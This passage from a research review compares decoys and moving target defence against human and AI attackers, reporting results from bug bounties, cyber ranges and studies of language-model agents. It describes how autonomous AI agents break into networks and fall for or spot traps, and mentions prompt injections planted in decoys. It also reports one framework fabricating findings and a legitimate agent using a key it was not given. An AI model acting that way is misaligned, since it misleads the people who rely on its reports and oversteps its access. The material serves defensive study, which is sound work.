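| Deliver malware through a web download | Succeeded | Partly succeeded |
| Run it on the victim's machine | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Spread to other machines | Succeeded | Partly blocked |
| Take remote control | Succeeded | Partly blocked |
| Steal data | Succeeded | Partly blocked |

"Partly blocked" means the defender would have had to act on information from the defence to stop that step. Changing the addresses added about 30 milliseconds of delay, which users would hardly notice.

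It's doubtful how much of the protection came from the movement. The scan failed because machines ignored requests from unknown or unauthorised senders. The defence had a list of which machines could connect to each other, and it treated any other connection as suspicious. This is closer to hardening than to movement, and a network with fixed addresses could use the same list. Van Leeuwen and colleagues didn't test the list with fixed addresses, so their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the movement.

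The attack also couldn't adapt. Van Leeuwen and colleagues kept it largely static so they could repeat it exactly, and they acknowledge that a live red-teamer would probably have tried something else in response to what happened. The test therefore shows which steps of one fixed plan the defence disrupted, but not how long it would delay a person who could change the plan.

Human attackers in the bug bounty failed to break the Morpheus processor, which re-randomises itself, and they had much longer to try than participants in the Tularosa study. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), the organisers supplied programs containing flaws that attackers could have exploited on an ordinary processor. This is therefore good evidence that Morpheus as a whole protects better than an ordinary processor.

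Morpheus's clean record still doesn't show how much re-randomisation helped, because there was no version of Morpheus with it turned off. The other secure processors in the programme did well too. If each of the ten vulnerabilities had been equally likely to turn up in any of the seven processors, a given processor would have had about a 21% chance of escaping them all. Morpheus was the second most popular target, which makes its record somewhat more impressive.

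The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) explains that Morpheus normally re-randomises at a low rate to save performance, but speeds up sharply when a program does something that looks like an attack. Some of Morpheus's success may therefore come from detecting attacks, an advantage that a moving target with a fixed rate wouldn't have.

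## Tests on AI attackers

AI agents can now break into some hardened networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. But the test favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, a set-up error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was actively defending the network.

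An agent of this kind is a language model connected to tools such as a network scanner. The model uses the result of each command to choose the next, until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. That makes it an adaptive attacker, but acting on wrong information wastes computing time rather than a person's working hours.

Scanning a network with an AI can be cheap. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) paid 0.2 to 0.3 cents to check one machine for known vulnerabilities, or $2 to $3 for a thousand. If a defender gave all thousand machines new addresses every hour, rescanning them after each change would cost the attacker $48 to $72 a day. The scans would still take time and might set off an alarm, but the cost alone is unlikely to deter a serious attacker.

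As in the tests on people, the defence is usually a set of decoys rather than a system that moves.

### Effort spent on decoys

In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attack a simulated network. The agent stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of thirty runs with them, ten for each of three decoy arrangements. When there were decoys, it used 88% to 92% of its commands on them.

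The thefts alone are weak evidence. If decoys made no difference, both successful thefts would still fall among the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time. The attacker also failed in eight of those ten runs, so it was too weak to test the decoys well. The wasted commands are more convincing, because an agent that could pick out the real machines would be unlikely to have spent nine tenths of its effort elsewhere.

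Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules. These were usually fast enough to try every route within the 75-minute limit, so passive decoys delayed them but rarely stopped them. On a network modelled on that of Equifax, a credit agency breached in 2017, one arrangement of decoys delayed one scripted attacker by 49% but another by only 2.5%. The second attacker already had the layout of the network, so it stole all the data before touching the decoys.

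That knowledge became a handicap when the defender leaked a false layout. On a network modelled on that of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, the false layout slowed the attacker with prior knowledge by 54.5% on average. Moving target defence also exploits reliance on prior knowledge, and both methods should work less well against an attacker that checks the layout on arrival.

Decoys were more effective when the defender responded to contact with them. In some arrangements, the defender restored any machine that had interacted with a decoy, which removed the attacker from that machine. Decoys also depended on good detection. On the Equifax network, one scripted attacker reached 86% of its goals against a layered arrangement of decoys, but only 3% once the defender added finer monitoring of each machine's activity.

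### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

An agent may waste commands on decoys because it can't recognise them, but recognising them doesn't always help. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave 21 language models Honeyquest, the questionnaire in which people had marked the lines they would exploit. Each model made three decisions on each of 174 short texts, for a total of 10,962. *Hacking the Hackers*, the company's summary of the study, reports that the models attacked traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the human participants.

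The models often recognised a trap before attacking it. When a model called something a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked 73% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in only 10% and attacked 68%. Across all 21 models, how often a model recognised traps was almost unrelated to whether it resisted them.

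Prinos and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't resist traps any better, but in their results, newer versions in two model families attacked a smaller share of traps. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked 92% of traps, version 4.7 attacked 77% and version 4.8 attacked 73%. GPT-5.4 attacked 82% and GPT-5.5 attacked 72%. Two families are too few to establish a trend, but a defender shouldn't assume that the next model will be as easy to catch.

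Attacking a suspected trap isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model thinks a password file has a 90% chance of being a trap, and a genuine one would be worth $100. Trying it pays on average if getting caught costs less than about $11. In a questionnaire, there is no penalty for getting caught, but the human participants had nothing to lose either, so this doesn't explain why the models took the bait twice as often. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model also answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory, so it couldn't investigate its suspicions.

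Traps also failed to distract the models from real weaknesses, although they had distracted people. The models marked real weaknesses correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people, and adding a trap made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the 90% of commands that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasted on decoys. The results probably differ because marking a second line in a questionnaire takes almost no extra effort, whereas an agent on a network has to use commands on each machine it investigates. An attacker able to run many agents at once would be in a situation closer to the questionnaire.

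In live attacks too, some attackers recognise a trap and still fall for it, but others don't. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake secrets in vulnerable web applications for *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. They didn't tell the attackers whether there were decoys, but asked them to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and check them. Claude Opus 4.8, which attacked 73% of the traps in the questionnaire, never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs.

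The other attacker was ARTEX, a framework that coordinates several AI agents. It came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Sometimes it caught a fake by checking for consistency, as when a page returned the same secret even for requests that should have failed. But in five reports it called one item a decoy and presented another planted value as genuine. In one, it rejected an administrator's password because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file.

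This comparison doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is harder to fool, because the two were tested differently. Only Opus 4.8 was instructed to note any decoys it saw. It also wrote down the one value it believed was the secret, whereas the researchers took a value from ARTEX's findings, report or command output and then judged whether ARTEX had treated it as genuine.

A warning about decoys might slow an AI attacker even if the attacker can't identify them. Tracebit's *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* describes a test of ten leading models in a live cloud environment, partly to see how an agent's behaviour changes when it learns there may be deception. According to hrbrmstr, the warning sharply reduced the models' success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. That would be evidence that uncertainty itself can hinder an AI attacker, which the Tularosa study couldn't confirm for people. However,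 Tracebit sells decoys, and the questionnaire study apparently found no similar benefit. Nobody has established whether the two results differ because of the environment, the wording of the prompts or the type of decoy.

### Telling the attacker what to look for

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested what happens when an agent is told how to recognise a decoy, rather than just given a general warning. Their agent probed the services on 11 small network set-ups and judged whether each was real. They ran every set-up 12 times with each of three models. The models had 27 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so they were small enough to run locally.

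One version of the agent received only the raw results of its probes, while the other also received a prompt that flagged known signs of decoys and explained how to use them to classify a service. The first correctly identified 19% of the decoys and the second identified 97%. Both versions' probes found these signs at nearly the same rate, so the first version usually had the evidence but failed to interpret it correctly.

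The second prompt nearly gave the answer away, because it pointed out the signs and supplied the rule for interpreting them. The 97% therefore measures how well a model applies published knowledge, rather than whether it can work out the signs for itself. The models sometimes did work them out without help. One, for example, found it suspicious that a login service accepted nonsensical usernames and passwords.

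The set-ups also had no real industrial equipment, only imitations, so an agent that called every industrial service a decoy would have been right every time. Identification of these decoys rose from 11% to 97%, but the test can't show whether the informed agent would have recognised a real industrial controller. The set-ups did include a real remote-login service, which the informed agent wrongly called a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

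The decoys were widely available open-source programs, so an attacker can study them in advance. The signs that give them away don't change when the decoys move, so moving them more often wouldn't help against an agent that knows those signs. Fixing the flaws in the imitation might help, at least until somebody published new ones.

Decoys did hinder an agent that lacked this knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues also tested PentestGPT, an existing framework for AI-assisted attacks, and it failed to engage properly with 626 of 1,008 decoys. It got stuck on 511 of them and never reached a verdict, and for the other 115 it made up a finding about a service it had never contacted.

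Xie and colleagues measured the cost of this sort of waste. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini a choice of 20 machines, of which 12 were genuine and vulnerable and 8 were decoys. A detection program examined each machine before the agent tried to break in, and it rejected half the decoys and none of the genuine machines. A second check, run after a break-in, cut the average amount the agent wasted on each decoy it entered from 50 cents to about 4 cents.

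With $5 to spend, the agent using both checks broke into an average of 3.66 genuine machines. An agent that chose targets at random broke into 2.33, and one that split its budget equally among the machines broke into 3. With only $1, all three did equally badly. These are averages of three runs, and the agent could break into only four of the machines, so the exact figures don't mean much.

The second check was always correct, but only because the experiment let genuine machines open connections to the verification server and blocked decoys from doing so. A test connection therefore revealed which was which. Defenders have good reason to restrict decoys this way, because an intruder could otherwise use them to attack someone else. Restricting genuine machines in the same way would remove this leak and make it harder to send stolen data out. The difference would be harder to hide where genuine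 machines need outside connections.

Some defences target the weaknesses of language models. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky exploit models' biases and limited memory to mislead agents or trap them in loops. Other defences put prompt injections in decoys, although *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such injections. Defences like these become less effective as the defender's knowledge of the attacker goes out of date.

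### Closing the weakness

Even when a decoy fools an agent, something else may be keeping the agent out. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the decoy's effect from that of other obstacles. A small model with 4 billion parameters attacked a web service 20 times under each of three conditions. The service held made-up records and had a debugging page that leaked the key needed to download them.

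| Condition | Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and a decoy | Shows a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, so the decoy added only detection. The agent tried the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions, and the service then blocked it.

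Even after twenty failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 16%. The test also favoured hardening. Ghifiardi told the agent where to find the debugging page and the records, and allowed it only eight requests, so closing the leak removed the only route it knew. A stronger attacker with more time might have looked for another weakness, and an early alert could then have prevented a theft.

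In an earlier trial, decoys placed beside a real weakness had no effect. In both sessions with decoys, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service, read the genuine key and downloaded the records in about a minute. The two sessions started from the same random seed and used the same number of requests, so they amount to little more than one observation. The result is still plausible, because an agent that has a direct route to its goal has little reason to explore. Roh and colleagues cite a similar finding for AgentTrap, a system that places decoys next to the vulnerable part of a website. It reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

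In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI defenders against an AI attacker. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to break into a simulated network and collect "flags", planted items that prove how far it got. The defenders could block connections, stop suspicious programs, replace credentials or set up decoys.

| AI defender | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
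|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| On one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate one on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The successful defenders kept the attacker out by closing off access. On the smaller network, a single defender with control of all the machines restricted logins and blocked connections within three minutes. On the larger network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count this as complete prevention, although it would also have kept out the company's employees and customers.

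Protecting one machine did little because others had the same flaw. On the smaller network, the attacker switched to an identical web server. On the larger one, a defender accidentally cut off both itself and the server it was protecting, but nine other servers were just as vulnerable. Moving target defence is partly a response to this kind of uniformity. Running different software on each server might have made the attacker work harder, but the experiment didn't include this.

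### Moving the attacker instead of the target

Roh and colleagues found a way to keep attackers away from an application while leaving it open. Before an attack, two AI agents read the application's code, list up to ten places an attacker is likely to target, and plan fake pages and secrets. During the attack, a router monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake secret or sends attack traffic to one of the listed places, the router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

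The researchers tested this on 40 applications with known critical flaws, then on 20 new ones. The attackers didn't know what the flaws were. The table shows how many real applications the attackers compromised.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Fixed decoys and routing | With decoys added during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
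| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The new tasks are the fairest test, because the researchers had developed the defence using Opus 4.8's attacks on the original 40. Each attacker made only one counted attempt per task under each condition, and nine of the 40 tasks had no valid ARTEX run against the fixed decoys. Even so, the reduction is too large to be due to chance.

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but they hit the copy instead of the real application. With fixed decoys, ARTEX broke into the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The defence therefore depends on identifying the attacker before a working attack reaches the real application. The router typically did this within five or six requests, or 20 to 27 seconds. In two runs, attack traffic reached the real application first, but it did no damage.

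It isn't clear how much the deception contributed. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with fixed decoys, the router identified the attacker from attack traffic aimed at one of the listed places, without relying on a fake page or secret. An ordinary filter could have blocked the attacker at the same moment. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with blocking, and they acknowledge that they can't say which is better.

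The last column of the table comes from a version that changed during the attack. Once the router had identified an attacker, another AI agent added new fake pages and files to the copy. This version also had extra rules for identifying attackers sooner. It let through one of Opus 4.8's attacks instead of five, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). These decoys appeared only after the attacker had been moved to the copy, so they could hardly have protected the real application. If this version really was better, the extra rules are the more likely reason.

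### Cutting off an attacker after an alert

After a decoy detects an intruder, the defence must still respond in time. Ghifiardi measured such a response on a cloud server. A test program logged in to a decoy with a valid key, the decoy raised an alert, and the real service then blocked the program. The first refusal came no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

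The 303 milliseconds start only when the attacker touches the decoy. Few attackers could do much in that time, but before touching the decoy, the test program could use its valid key freely. The agent that ignored the decoys and stole the records in a minute would never have set off the alert.

Several agents working together are harder to cut off. In one trial, three agents used the fake key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them. The service refused all 58 of their later requests, but the other agents kept their access. If such agents shared what they learned, one could test a suspicious key while the rest waited. The attacker would lose one agent and learn which key to avoid.

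Blocking also requires the defender to recognise a returning attacker. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, each attacker used its own fixed connection, so the router never had to work out which visitor was which. They acknowledge that an attacker who changed identity would be treated as a new visitor. Attackers can therefore use movement too, changing addresses to make the defender's knowledge out of date.

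Legitimate AI agents can also trip alarms. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions, but it read the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost access to the service. An alert from a decoy therefore isn't proof of an attack. Ghifiardi recommends temporary and limited responses, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. A company that permanently cancelled an agent's access after one alert might disable its own software.

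### Whether changing the credentials would have helped

The AI defenders tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could replace credentials, and one result suggests that doing so helps. On a more realistic company network, a smaller model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet it lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. The smaller model never replaced the credentials, but it also locked itself out, so we can't tell from this comparison which failure caused its losses.

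None of these studies compares the same AI attacker on the same network with and without regular changes of address, platform or credentials. Their timings give a rough idea of how often these changes would have to happen. The agent that bypassed the decoys in Ghifiardi's first trial needed about a minute to find the key and download the records. Replacing the key every hour would have interrupted only about one such attack in 60, and replacing it every two minutes would have interrupted about half.

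An interrupted agent could also have tried again. If the debugging page always showed the current key, the agent would only have had to reread the page. Changing the key more often would then mostly have made more work for the legitimate programs that needed each new key.
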